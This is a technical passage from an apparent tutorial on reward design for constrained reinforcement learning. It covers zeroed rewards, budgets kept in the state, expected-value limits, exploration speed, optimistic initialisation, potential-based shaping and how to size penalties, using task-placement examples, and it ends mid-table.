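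Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a 16-by-16 maze with lava, where the agent lost 0.1 for each step and received 30 for every step spent on the target. Their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one. A method with a Lagrange multiplier succeeded in 3 easy runs and 1 hard run, and a standard algorithm without special handling succeeded in 2 of each. These results can't be attributed to termination alone, because their agent also had a memory network that helped it generalise to states it had rarely seen. They added the network because an agent whose episodes keep ending early sees only a small part of the maze.

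The maze also shows that a reward with the right best policy can still favour the wrong behaviour during learning. Reaching the target quickly earns several hundred, so the best policy avoids the lava even when rₑ = 0. But an agent that hasn't yet found the target loses 3.2 by wandering for all 32 steps and only about 0.1 by walking into the lava straight away. For the lava to be the worse choice for this agent too, rₑ would have to be below about −3.1.

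### Budgets belong in the state

If the state includes the remaining budget, the designer can test a cumulative constraint at each step. The agent also needs this information to account for past use of the budget when it plans.

Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1 unit. In the first step, chance determines whether the agent uses 1 unit or none. In the second, the agent chooses between a fast link, which gives a reward of 3 and uses 1 unit, and a slow link, which gives a reward of 1 and uses none. Going over budget zeroes the reward.

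| Policy | Average reward | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.5 | 50% |
| Always slow | 1 | 0% |
| Fast only if the budget is unspent | 2 | 0% |

The third policy is best on both counts, but the agent can follow it only if the state includes the remaining budget. Without that information, the best policy is to use the fast link every time and exceed the budget in half the episodes. A replacement penalty above 1 would prevent this, but the agent would then always choose the slow link and leave any budget unused.

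Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this into a general method. Their agent carries a number z, which starts at the budget d and falls as the agent incurs a safety cost l:

z ← (z − l) / γₗ

Here γₗ is the discount factor for the safety cost. Dividing by it converts the remaining budget into the units of the next step. If later costs count for 10% less each step, a budget of 10 becomes 9 / 0.9 = 10 after a cost of 1, because the remaining 9 can cover a cost of 10 at the next step. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set γₗ to 1, so z was the amount left.

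The agent minimises a task cost c while z is at least 0. Once it exceeds the budget, each step has a fixed cost n instead of c. In an episode of fixed length, adding n to every reward gives n − c within the budget and 0 afterwards, so Sauté RL is rest-of-episode zeroing with n as the added constant and the budget included in the state.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal values for finite n converge to those for infinite n as n grows. In practice n has to be finite, and they acknowledge that even a large n may not approximate the infinite case well in some settings.

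Their ablations on a simulated double pendulum, with a budget of 40, match the two-link example quite closely. When they removed z from the state, the agent left much of its budget unspent and did much worse at the task. In a simpler pendulum problem, removing z did little harm, because every test began from nearly the same position and the agent had spent about the same amount by any given time. A designer who tested only on the simpler problem could easily conclude that the state doesn't need to include the budget.

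They also varied n. The task cost lay between 0 and 1, so n = 0 gave overspending the lowest cost, which is the sign problem again. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went far over budget. That number rose somewhat at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large values make training numerically unstable, but the differences were small overall.

On the simpler pendulum, three learning algorithms with this modification kept every test run within budget, while methods that limit only the average cost did not. On harder navigation tasks, a few runs still exceeded the budget. The guarantee holds for the exact best policy with an infinite penalty, and a trained network only approximates that policy. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

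Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, make two main criticisms of Sauté RL. First, the penalty is the same for every violation, so the agent may learn little from the difference between a slight violation and a severe one. Second, they cite a proof that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind Q-learning, can't optimise an all-or-nothing test of the total in problems that run forever with discounting. The second criticism doesn't affect a problem with a fixed number of placements, but the first applies to any zeroed reward. A flat penalty fits a hard constraint, since no violation is acceptable, but it gives the agent little guidance on how to satisfy the constraint.

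In some problems, it may be easier to allow no cost at all. Sun and colleagues also tried setting the budget to zero, so that any cost ended the episode. In a car-navigation task with a budget of 50, this led to lower costs and higher rewards than including the remaining budget and time in the state. The stricter problem has a worse best policy in theory, but their agent learned it better. This works only where the agent can do the task without incurring any cost, so it wouldn't work for a resource like memory, which every placement uses.

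Memory also differs from these budgets because a device gets it back when a task finishes. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) distinguishes an **almost-sure constraint**, under which the final total stays within the budget in every possible episode, from an **anytime constraint**, under which the running total does so at every step. The two are the same if costs are never negative. But for memory, the designer needs the anytime version. If a device with 2 units of memory takes on 3 and later releases 2, the final total of 1 is within the budget even though the device ran out of memory along the way.

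Rules that link two decisions also depend on the past. Suppose the two halves of a private image must go to different devices, and it doesn't matter which half goes where. If the state doesn't record where the first half went, any reward that makes both permitted arrangements optimal must make either device optimal for either half, so the two forbidden arrangements become optimal too. Adding the first half's device to the state is enough to fix this. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action (and possibly the next state). They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task or reports that none exists.

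### Limits on an average

In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit applies only to the *expected* total. Adding information to the state may not help in this case, because the best policy may have to choose some actions at random.

The smallest example has one step and two actions. The first action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has 0 for both. The expected cost may be at most 0.5. Always taking the first action breaks this limit, and always taking the second earns nothing, so the best policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 0.5.

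No single reward makes that policy the only optimal one. Suppose the designer gives a reward of x for the first action and y for the second. An agent that takes the first action with probability p has an expected reward of px + (1 − p)y. If x is larger, the best p is 1, and if y is larger, it is 0. If they are equal, every p is equally good, so the coin toss and breaking the limit every time are both optimal.

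In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) uses this kind of problem to challenge the claim that a single reward can capture any goal. The usual reply is that a Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into a penalty of the right size. In the one-step example, the right multiplier is 1, which makes the first action worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the second, so even the right penalty only produces the tie. Szepesvári also simulated an equivalent problem in which the program adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, as in nearly all the published methods of the time, the multiplier settled but the policy kept swinging between the two extremes.

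Another of Szepesvári's examples shows how a constraint on an average lets a surplus in some cases offset a deficit in others. The agent starts either in a state where it automatically earns a surplus on the constraint, or in one where the rewarding action runs up a deficit of the same size. If half the episodes start in the first state, the agent may take the rewarding action every time in the second. If only 20% do, it may take that action at most one time in four. What the agent may do in one state therefore depends on how often it starts in the other. Sootla and colleagues saw something similar on the double pendulum, where methods that limited average cost prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

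An experiment by Moghimi and Ávila Pires shows how far this departs from a hard limit. They trained agents to drive a simulated car to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Some agents had a limit on their average cost. Another had a limit on its average *excess* over 25, so episodes below 25 couldn't offset episodes above it.

| Limit applies to | Cost so far in the state? | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
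|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Average excess over 25 | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

All three agents met the budget on average, but two exceeded it in about three episodes out of ten. Adding the running cost to the state made no real difference while the limit still applied to the average. Limiting the excess instead nearly eliminated the violations but reduced the return by about 18%.

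Randomised policies are also awkward in practice. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and Szepesvári points out that a system that chooses at random is harder to explain or hold to account. Ruling out randomness makes the problem NP-hard to solve exactly, although McMahan found a polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy when there is a single expected, almost-sure or anytime limit.

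In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues answer Szepesvári by working out which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between uncertain outcomes and prove that a standard reward can express it exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over time.

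Limits on an average violate two of them. One is **independence**, which requires that a preference for X over Y not reverse when both are mixed with the same third outcome. In the one-step example, taking the costly action for certain breaks the limit, so the free action is preferable. If each option is replaced with a coin toss between it and the free action, the costly option becomes an even chance of the costly action, which meets the limit and earns 0.5 on average. The other option is still the free action, which earns 0, so the preference reverses.

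The other is **continuity**, which requires that some mixture of a better and a worse option be exactly as good as an option ranked between them. The even coin toss is better than the free action, which is better than taking the costly action for certain. But mixing the coin toss with any share of the certain costly action goes over the limit and is worse than the free action, so no mixture is exactly as good as the free action.

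The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a limit on an average counts as a proper goal. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by their definition, which will not persuade someone who has to meet a quota on average emissions. For a privacy cap, however, the reversal is a good reason to doubt that the limit should have been stated as an average, because few owners of a private image would accept a leak even if it happened only half the time.

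A strict hard constraint avoids the reversal but still violates continuity, because no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of breaking the constraint. A finite reward can't express that preference exactly, but its best policy can often still be the right one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a suitable reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, as long as the policy depends only on the current state. But no reward can also rank all the other policies correctly for a goal such as "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold", except in trivial cases, for example when every policy meets the threshold.

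How the reward ranks the other policies matters because training rarely finds the exact best one. Suppose the best policy under whole-episode zeroing is feasible and earns 1.5, but the agent has so far found only two others. One never breaks a limit and earns 1. The other earns 1.5 in 90% of episodes and breaks a limit in the remaining 10%, where it earns 0, so it averages 1.35. The agent will choose the second, even though the reward has the right best policy. A bonus of more than 3.5 for each episode without a violation would reverse that choice.

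## Why learning from zeroed rewards is slow

An agent can need much more training with one reward function than with another, even when both have the same best policy. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Only about 5,000 made the intended route the best policy. The researchers trained a Q-learning agent on each of those for 10,000 steps and counted how often the action it rated highest was the intended one. The counts varied widely, although all 5,000 would have produced the intended behaviour with enough training.

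With zeroed rewards, learning speed depends mostly on how often the agent earns a nonzero reward while its policy is still poor.

### How often a random agent earns a reward

Suppose an untrained agent must place 20 tasks at random, and half the possible placements are feasible at each step. The chance that all 20 are feasible is 0.5²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. It therefore matters a great deal whether an infeasible placement zeroes the reward for the whole episode or only for that step.

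| Scope of zeroing | Episodes that earn anything | Rewarded steps per episode, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | Nearly all | 10 |
| Rest-of-episode | 50% | 1 |
| Whole-episode | One in about a million | 0.00002 |

Under whole-episode zeroing, the agent would need about three million episodes for a 95% chance of earning any reward. This number depends heavily on the share of placements that are feasible. Random episodes succeed 12% of the time if 90% of placements are feasible, but only about 1% of the time if 80% are. The share also tends to fall during an episode as devices fill up, so later steps are harder than in this calculation.

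The format of the action also affects how often random choices satisfy the constraints. In Baccour and colleagues' six-device example, only 6 of the 64 possible lists name exactly one device, as the single-assignment rule requires. An agent that drew lists at random would place a layer of eight maps without breaking the rule about once in 168 million episodes. Zeroing the whole episode's reward after a violation would therefore have left the agent with almost no rewards to learn from, whereas under per-step zeroing about 9% of random actions satisfy the rule.

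One success is also not enough for Q-learning, because reward spreads backwards one step at a time. Suppose exactly one of two devices is feasible at each of the 20 steps, and the learning rate is 1. The first success takes about a million episodes and raises only the value of the last placement. To raise the value of the second-last placement, the agent must get through that step by chance again, which takes about half a million more episodes, and so on back to the start, for a total of about two million. An agent that stores and replays its past steps can avoid most of the episodes after the first success, but it still has to find that success.

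In the two-task example, whole-episode zeroing had the right best policy and per-step zeroing had the wrong one. The frequencies favour the opposite choice, so a designer often has to trade a reward that is right against one that is frequent. With only two steps, there is no real conflict. Under whole-episode zeroing, an agent that puts private task 1 on the trusted device A and then acts at random earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0 if it starts with B. Even random play points to the right first move. (Under per-step zeroing the averages are 1.25 for A and 1.75 for B, so random play points to the violation.)

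*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) finds that an agent can solve many common test environments by estimating how well each action turns out when it acts randomly afterwards, and then looking ahead by a few steps or none. So sparse reward doesn't by itself prevent learning. But with 20 placements, a correct first move followed by random play succeeds on average once in 524,288 episodes, and a wrong one never succeeds. The difference still favors the correct move, but the agent would need a huge number of episodes to detect it.

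Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, show that intermediate rewards can reduce the number of samples needed. In their example, an agent has 13 steps to cross a grid to a goal, exactly as many as it needs. With a reward only at the goal, epsilon-greedy exploration needs on the order of A¹³ samples, where A is the number of actions. With four actions, that is about 67 million. If the agent also earns a small reward at "breadcrumbs" placed every B steps along the route, the exponent in their bound falls from 13 to B, because the agent only has to find the next breadcrumb by chance.

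Zeroing rewards for the rest of the episode works similarly when each feasible placement earns an immediate reward. The agent learns the first placement, then reaches the second more often, and learns the later placements in order.

Dann and colleagues also tried crumbs that led away from the goal, into a corner. The best policy did not change, but the agent learned to follow the crumbs and then needed exponentially many episodes to discover the goal. In task placement, a feasible placement is this kind of crumb if it earns a reward but uses up a device that a later task needs.

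### Q-learning from starting values of zero

Programs commonly start Q-learning with every value at zero. When the agent then breaks a limit and earns 0, and every value in the next state is also 0, the update is

Q ← 0 + η(0 + γ × 0 − 0) = 0

The violating action now has the same value as one the agent has never tried. Nothing steers the agent towards the untried action, so it may repeat the violation. If the program breaks ties by taking the first device on its list, the agent will pick that device every time except when it explores at random.

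A negative reward for the violation breaks the tie. With a reward of −1 and η = 0.1, the value of the violating action falls to −0.1, below the untried action's value of 0. This saves few tries on a single decision. If only one of ten devices is feasible, finding it takes ten tries on average by random choice and 5.5 if the agent rules out each device that fails. The saving is far larger when many decisions must all be right.

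In this version of the 20-step problem, one of the two devices is feasible at each step, and a violation ends the episode. The agent always takes the highest-valued action and breaks ties at random. Completing all 20 placements earns an extra reward of 1.

| Reward for a feasible placement | Reward for a violation | Failed episodes before the first success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About a million |
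| 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

With the −1, the agent makes each mistake at most once, so it can fail at most 20 times. With a reward of 1 for each feasible placement, it may repeat a mistake, but it keeps every correct placement it finds. Either signal is enough here, and learning stalls only when the agent gets neither. A zero for violations therefore slows learning much less when feasible placements also earn an immediate reward.

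In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved a more general version of this contrast. Earlier work had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge often needs exponential time to reach a goal, even when nothing is random. Koenig and Simmons showed that simply changing the task's representation or the starting values makes the problem tractable. In the **goal-reward representation**, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, much as it does under whole-episode zeroing. In the **action-penalty representation**, it loses 1 for every action until it reaches the goal.

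According to Sowerby and colleagues' summary of the result, Q-learning with value estimates that start at zero can need exponentially more steps as the number of states grows under the goal reward. Under the action penalty, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or O(|A||S|²). Each penalty lowers the estimated value of an action the agent has tried, so the agent keeps moving on to actions it has tried less.

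Koenig and Simmons make fairly strict assumptions in *Exploration with and without a Map*: each action always has the same result, the agent observes its state fully, the environment doesn't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent keeps its action values in a table, uses a learning rate of 1 and always takes the highest-valued action. The bound counts only the steps until the agent first reaches a goal, not those needed to learn the best route.

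Under these assumptions, reaching the goal takes O(n³) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of states, and no method that starts without a map has a better worst case. In the hardest example in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996), each state has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to each earlier state. Any method that starts without a map may need (n³ − n)/6 steps there, which is 1,330 for 20 states. The paper also shows that learning a model of the actions, or knowing the layout of the states beforehand, reduces the complexity further.

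Resource allocation rarely meets all these conditions. Other users' tasks make outcomes partly random, and an agent often can't undo a placement within an episode. The bounds therefore don't apply directly, but the mechanism behind them still does, as the 20-step example shows.

Sowerby and colleagues found the same contrast in a chain of 60 states, where an agent could move left or right. The agent learned much faster with an action penalty than with a goal reward. One reason is the **action gap**, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. With a discount factor of 0.95, the smallest gap was about 0.002 with the goal reward and 0.05 with the penalty. A far smaller error in the value estimates could therefore reverse the agent's choice with the goal reward.

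They also tested extra rewards at every third state. When these were all equal, the agent learned more slowly than with a step penalty and a goal reward alone. It did significantly better with extra rewards that rose towards the goal.

A penalty for violations can also slow learning if it is too large. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) varied the reward for entering lava between 0 and −5 in a small maze, again with all values starting at zero. Learning took longer to converge with larger penalties.

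### Starting values and shifted rewards

Rewarding feasible placements immediately can create a different problem, in which the agent keeps choosing a worse placement because it tried that one first. Suppose task 2 arrives while both devices are free, so that A would earn 3 and B would earn 0.5. If the agent tries B first, then with η = 0.1 the value of B rises to 0.05 while A stays at 0, and the agent now prefers B. With ε = 0.1, it tries A on only 5% of visits. The first try raises A to 0.3, which is still below B's estimate by then, and the second raises it to 0.57. The agent therefore needs about 40 visits to learn to prefer A.

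Starting both values at 3 solves this. Trying B lowers its value to 2.75, so the agent picks A next and stays with it. This is **optimistic initialization**, in which every action starts with a value at least as high as anything it could earn, and the agent has to try an action to find out that it is worse. Too much optimism slows learning, though. If both values start at 5, the agent tries B six times before it settles on A.

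Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, derive the general rule from a single update. Suppose every step away from the goal has the same reward r, and all values start at Qᵢ. After one update, the value of an action the agent has tried is

Qᵢ + η(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Qᵢ), where Q∞ = r / (1 − γ)

If Qᵢ is above Q∞, tried actions lose value and the agent explores systematically. If the two are equal, it behaves randomly. If Qᵢ is below Q∞, tried actions gain value and the agent keeps returning to places it already knows. With a sparse zeroed reward and values starting at zero, r and Qᵢ are both 0, so Qᵢ equals Q∞ and the agent behaves randomly.

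In their 20-by-20 maze, an agent with higher starting values found the goal sooner in the first trials, but later took more steps to reach it because it kept exploring. They left out the runs with starting values below Q∞ because the agent took too long to reach the goal. In a second task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright and received a reward of 1 near the top and 0 elsewhere. It had great difficulty with starting values of 0 and learned more quickly with 0.1.

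Under this rule, adding a completion bonus can slow learning. The bonus is the constant k that makes feasible rewards positive or large enough to outweigh a violation. It raises Q∞, so starting values of zero become pessimistic. With k = 3 in the example above, the reward is 3.5 for B and 6 for A. The agent now has to try A nine times before A's estimated value exceeds B's, which takes about 180 visits instead of 40. A designer who adds a bonus should also raise the starting values by k for each remaining step. In episodes of fixed length, a replacement penalty of k ranks policies the same way as the bonus and avoids this problem.

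Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as changing the starting values, as Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. If the designer adds b to each reward, every true value rises by b/(1 − γ) while the starting values stay the same. With γ = 0.95, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is like raising every starting value by 10. Shifting rewards is useful with neural networks, where setting a starting value for every state and action is harder than in a table.

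Sun, Han and colleagues found that shifting rewards by −0.5 improved exploration in deep Q-learning on a hill-climbing car and four grid-navigation tasks. A popular curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, made plain deep Q-learning perform worse. The bonus is positive everywhere at first, so it acts as an upward shift and makes the starting values pessimistic. It helped once the researchers subtracted a constant to keep it negative. They acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift. More recently, *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies reward shifting to an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm's settings.

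The b/(1 − γ) formula assumes that rewards continue forever. If episodes can end early, a downward shift gives the agent an incentive to end them, possibly by breaking a limit. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) removes this incentive by shifting rewards down by 1 − γ per step and adding a final reward of γᵐ − 1 when an episode ends m steps before the maximum. This final reward equals the total discounted shift over the missing steps, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps missing, it is about −0.65.

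Optimism also leads the agent to try every infeasible action it hasn't ruled out. This is harmless in a simulator, but on real devices each try may leak a real picture.

### Policy gradients and the baseline

A policy-gradient method has no starting values to raise, so a zero reward affects it differently. Suppose a policy chooses among devices A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, where each device has its own θ. Every θ starts at 0, so each probability is 1/3. A earns 3, B earns 1, and C is infeasible and earns 0. After the agent picks a device with probability p and receives a return G, REINFORCE adds η(G − b)(1 − p) to that device's θ, where η is the learning rate and b is the baseline. It subtracts η(G − b)q from the θ of each other device, where q is that other device's probability.

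This table shows the probability of the chosen device after one update with η = 0.1, first with no baseline and then with a baseline of 4/3, the average return.

| Device chosen | Return | No baseline | Baseline of 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.403 | 0.371 |
| B | 1 | 0.356 | 0.326 |
| C (infeasible) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.304 |

Without a baseline, the update is proportional to the return, so a violation with a return of 0 changes nothing. C becomes less likely only when the agent picks another device and the update raises that device's probability. With the baseline, the update uses −4/3 instead of 0, so the violation itself lowers C's probability.

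The average change in each θ over the three possible choices is the same in both columns, and for C it is −0.044. With the baseline, the agent can learn from a failure when it happens, but its average update away from the violation is no larger.

A baseline also doesn't help when every episode fails. The average return is then 0, so the baseline is 0 and there is no update. Replacing each 0 with −1 doesn't help either, because the baseline becomes −1 and the difference is still 0. A downward shift that helps Q-learning with a sparse reward therefore does nothing for a policy-gradient method with an accurate baseline. The agent needs some variation in its returns. The same problem occurs in language model training when every answer in a sampled group scores zero.

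### What a zero leaves out

Even when a zero reward lowers an action's probability, it doesn't indicate which action to take instead. In the example above, C's lost probability is split equally between A and B. If B were also infeasible, half of that probability would go to another action that violates the constraint.

The agent also can't tell from a zero which limit it broke. Suppose a placement exceeds both a device's memory and its privacy cap. If the agent then finds a device with enough memory but still exceeds the privacy cap, the reward stays at zero. And because slight and severe violations both get zero, the agent can't tell when it is getting closer to meeting a limit.

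This problem gets worse as the number of limits grows. If a random action satisfies each limit 95% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies three limits 86% of the time but 60 limits only 5% of the time. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms, such as limits on joint torque and foot contact. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot earned an average reward of 0 across four training runs. They explain that an agent in a forbidden region always loses all future reward, so it never learns how to get out.

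Information in the state, such as the resource and privacy flags in RL-DistPrivacy, can partly make up for what is missing from the reward. The agent still has to learn what the flags mean, but it can then apply what it learns from one device and layer to many others.

### Adding signal without changing the best policy

The safest way to give earlier credit is **potential-based shaping**, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising each state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

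F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, no route gives the agent a net gain from the shaping. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) restates the guarantee that any policy that is best with the shaping is also best without it.

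In the two-task example with whole-episode zeroing, a sensible potential is 1 after task 1 goes to A and 0 everywhere else. The program gives the original reward at the end, and γ is 1.

| Plan | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then A | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| A then B (feasible) | 1 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B then A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B then B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, but Q-learning now credits the correct first placement immediately, even in an episode that later fails. Per-step zeroing also gives early credit, but it lets the agent keep the reward, so it can change the best policy. The same would happen here if the potential did not return to 0 at the end of the episode. The potential must also depend only on the state, so if it counts past violations, the state has to record them.

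Wiewiora proves that shaping gives a Q-learning agent the same updates as adding the potential Φ(s) to its starting values. With the usual ways of choosing actions, including epsilon-greedy, an agent with shaping and an agent with these starting values behave identically. When the Q-values are stored in a table, the designer can set the starting values directly instead of using shaping. A badly chosen potential can also slow learning in the same way as pessimistic starting values.

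Dann and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by studying exploration. Shaping leaves the total return of every policy unchanged, so it doesn't change their measure of how hard the problem is for epsilon-greedy exploration. They attribute shaping's practical success to its effect on starting values.

REINFORCE gains even less from shaping. The shaped return from any step is the original return minus Φ(s), so the potential acts only as a baseline. In the first row of the table, the return from step 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, so the correct first placement gets no credit.

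An arbitrary progress reward has no such guarantee. Matignon and colleagues gave their maze agent a penalty equal to the squared distance to the goal, ignoring walls. After a few trials, it began to get stuck in dead ends that were close to the goal in a straight line. When they instead used a distance-based guess to set the starting values, the agent learned much faster and the dead ends caused no trouble, because experience gradually overwrote the guess. For task placement, a natural starting guess would be a rough estimate of how much room each choice leaves.

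**Hindsight relabelling** also gets signal from failures, by treating a failed episode as a success at a different goal. If the agent puts 12 maps on a device with a cap of eight, the episode earns 0, but it would have succeeded with a cap of 12. When the cap is one of the agent's inputs, the program can store a second copy of the episode with the cap changed to 12 and the reward recalculated. The agent then learns to satisfy loose caps, and a neural network may apply some of that learning to strict ones. This method suits numerical limits such as memory and privacy caps, but it doesn't help with the rule that an action must name exactly one device, because that rule has no looser version.

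Relabelling doesn't change the best policy if the relabelled experience is accurate for the new goal. The agent's input must include the changed cap, or the agent will learn that 12 maps are acceptable under a cap of eight. The learning method must also be able to learn from another policy's experience, as Q-learning can, and the cap must affect only the reward, not what happens next.

Relabelling can also produce wrong success rates when outcomes are random. Suppose an action uses 1 unit of bandwidth half the time and 3 units the other half. If the program always relabels an episode with the amount it actually used, every episode relabelled with a cap of 1 is one in which the action used 1 unit, so the action seems to meet that cap every time instead of half the time. The program can avoid this by choosing the new cap without looking at the outcome, for instance by storing each episode under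 both caps. It then gets the correct success rates of 50% for the cap of 1 and 100% for the cap of 3.

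## Using a penalty instead, and how large to make it

When a violation zeroes the reward, how strongly it is discouraged depends on the size of the feasible rewards. With a penalty, the designer sets that strength directly and has to get it right. The agent can still gain by breaking the limit if the penalty is too small, and it may fail to learn the task at all if the penalty is too large.

### Working out the size by hand

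Suppose the two-task example has a replacement penalty, so that any placement that breaks a limit earns −p.

| Plan | Return | With p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A then A | 1 − p | −1 |
| A then B (feasible) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B then A | 3 − p | 1 |
| B then B | 0.5 − p | −1.5 |

As before, B then A is the only violating plan that can earn more than the feasible one, and it earns less once p exceeds 1.5. In any problem small enough to list every plan, the designer can do the same calculation for each violating plan by taking what it earns on its non-violating steps, subtracting the return of the best feasible plan, and dividing by the number of violations. The penalty has to exceed the largest result.

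With discounting, the penalty needed also depends on when the violation happens. If task 2 arrives first, an agent can put it on A for a reward of 3 and break a limit with the private task one step later. The agent discounts that later penalty, so p must exceed 2.5/γ − 1, which is 1.5 when γ = 1, 1.63 when γ = 0.95 and 4 when γ = 0.5.

### Violations that arrive late

In that reversed order, once task 2 fills device A, the agent hasn't broken a limit yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state **irrecoverable**. Their example is a car moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The mistake was driving that fast, so a penalty at the collision has to be large enough to influence a decision made several steps earlier.

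They work out how large the penalty C must be for problems in which a violation is permanent, so that the agent receives −C at every step from then on. H is the largest possible number of steps from an unsafe action to the first −C, counting the step of the action itself. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth

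[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever, so it is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The unsafe action is always worse if the first amount is below the second, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

(Thomas and colleagues define their horizon from the irrecoverable state, one step after the unsafe action, but use it in the proof as if it started at the action. Anyone who measures the delay their way should add 1.)

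For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives a one-off penalty of C/(1 − γ) if the designer prefers to end the episode at the violation rather than keep applying C at each step.

| Delay H | Per step, γ = 0.95 | One-off, γ = 0.95 | Per step, γ = 0.99 | One-off, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 13.4 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 12 | 240 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 128 | 709 | 14,180 | 2.6 | 262 |

In task placement, a mistake can come long before the penalty it causes. Some layers in RL-DistPrivacy have 128 feature maps, and an agent that places the first few on the wrong device may not run out of room until the last. With that study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty at the end of such a layer would have to be about 14,000 times the largest ordinary reward to deter a mistake at the start. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would reduce this to 262 times.

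Setting C to 0 shows when a permanent zero is enough without any penalty. The condition becomes

r_min > r_max(1 − γᴴ)

With γ = 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, every feasible reward has to be above 0.40 if the delay is 10 steps and above 0.92 if it is 50. A permanent zero therefore works when feasible rewards are nearly equal or violations follow quickly. If rewards ranged from 1 to 8, as they can with the device-reuse bonus in RL-DistPrivacy, a permanent zero would be sure to work only for delays of up to two steps. The condition also requires the zero to last forever, so it doesn't cover short episodes.

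The bound depends only on the range of rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay. The engineer has to specify which states are violations but not which are irrecoverable. The bound is a worst-case figure, though, and it assumes that each action always has the same result.

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on ten-step sequences generated by that model, so it can anticipate some violations. It recalculates C from the rewards it has seen. They tested it on simulated walking robots, after removing the constant "alive bonus" that the standard versions of most of these tasks give for every step without a fall. That bonus has the same effect as the hidden penalty k from the zeroed reward, so leaving it in would have made the test less clear. Their agent earned comparable rewards with far fewer violations than several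 methods that don't learn a model. Their proof covers an agent that uses the worst of several predicted outcomes, but in the experiments they averaged the predictions because using the worst one seemed to make the agent explore too little.

### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a single penalty p for reaching a failure state. Their **viability kernel** is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. From any state outside it, the agent eventually fails. They prove that if there is an upper limit on how long that takes, there is a finite threshold p* such that whenever p is above p*, every optimal policy stays inside the kernel and earns as much as any safe policy can.

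Any penalty above p* has the same effect. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on p. Raising p only lowers the returns of policies that were already worse. In the two-task example, the feasible plan earns 1.5 whether p is 2 or 2,000.

The threshold depends heavily on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it with a discount factor of 0.6 for a simulated satellite that must stay high enough not to crash and low enough to keep radio contact.

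| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
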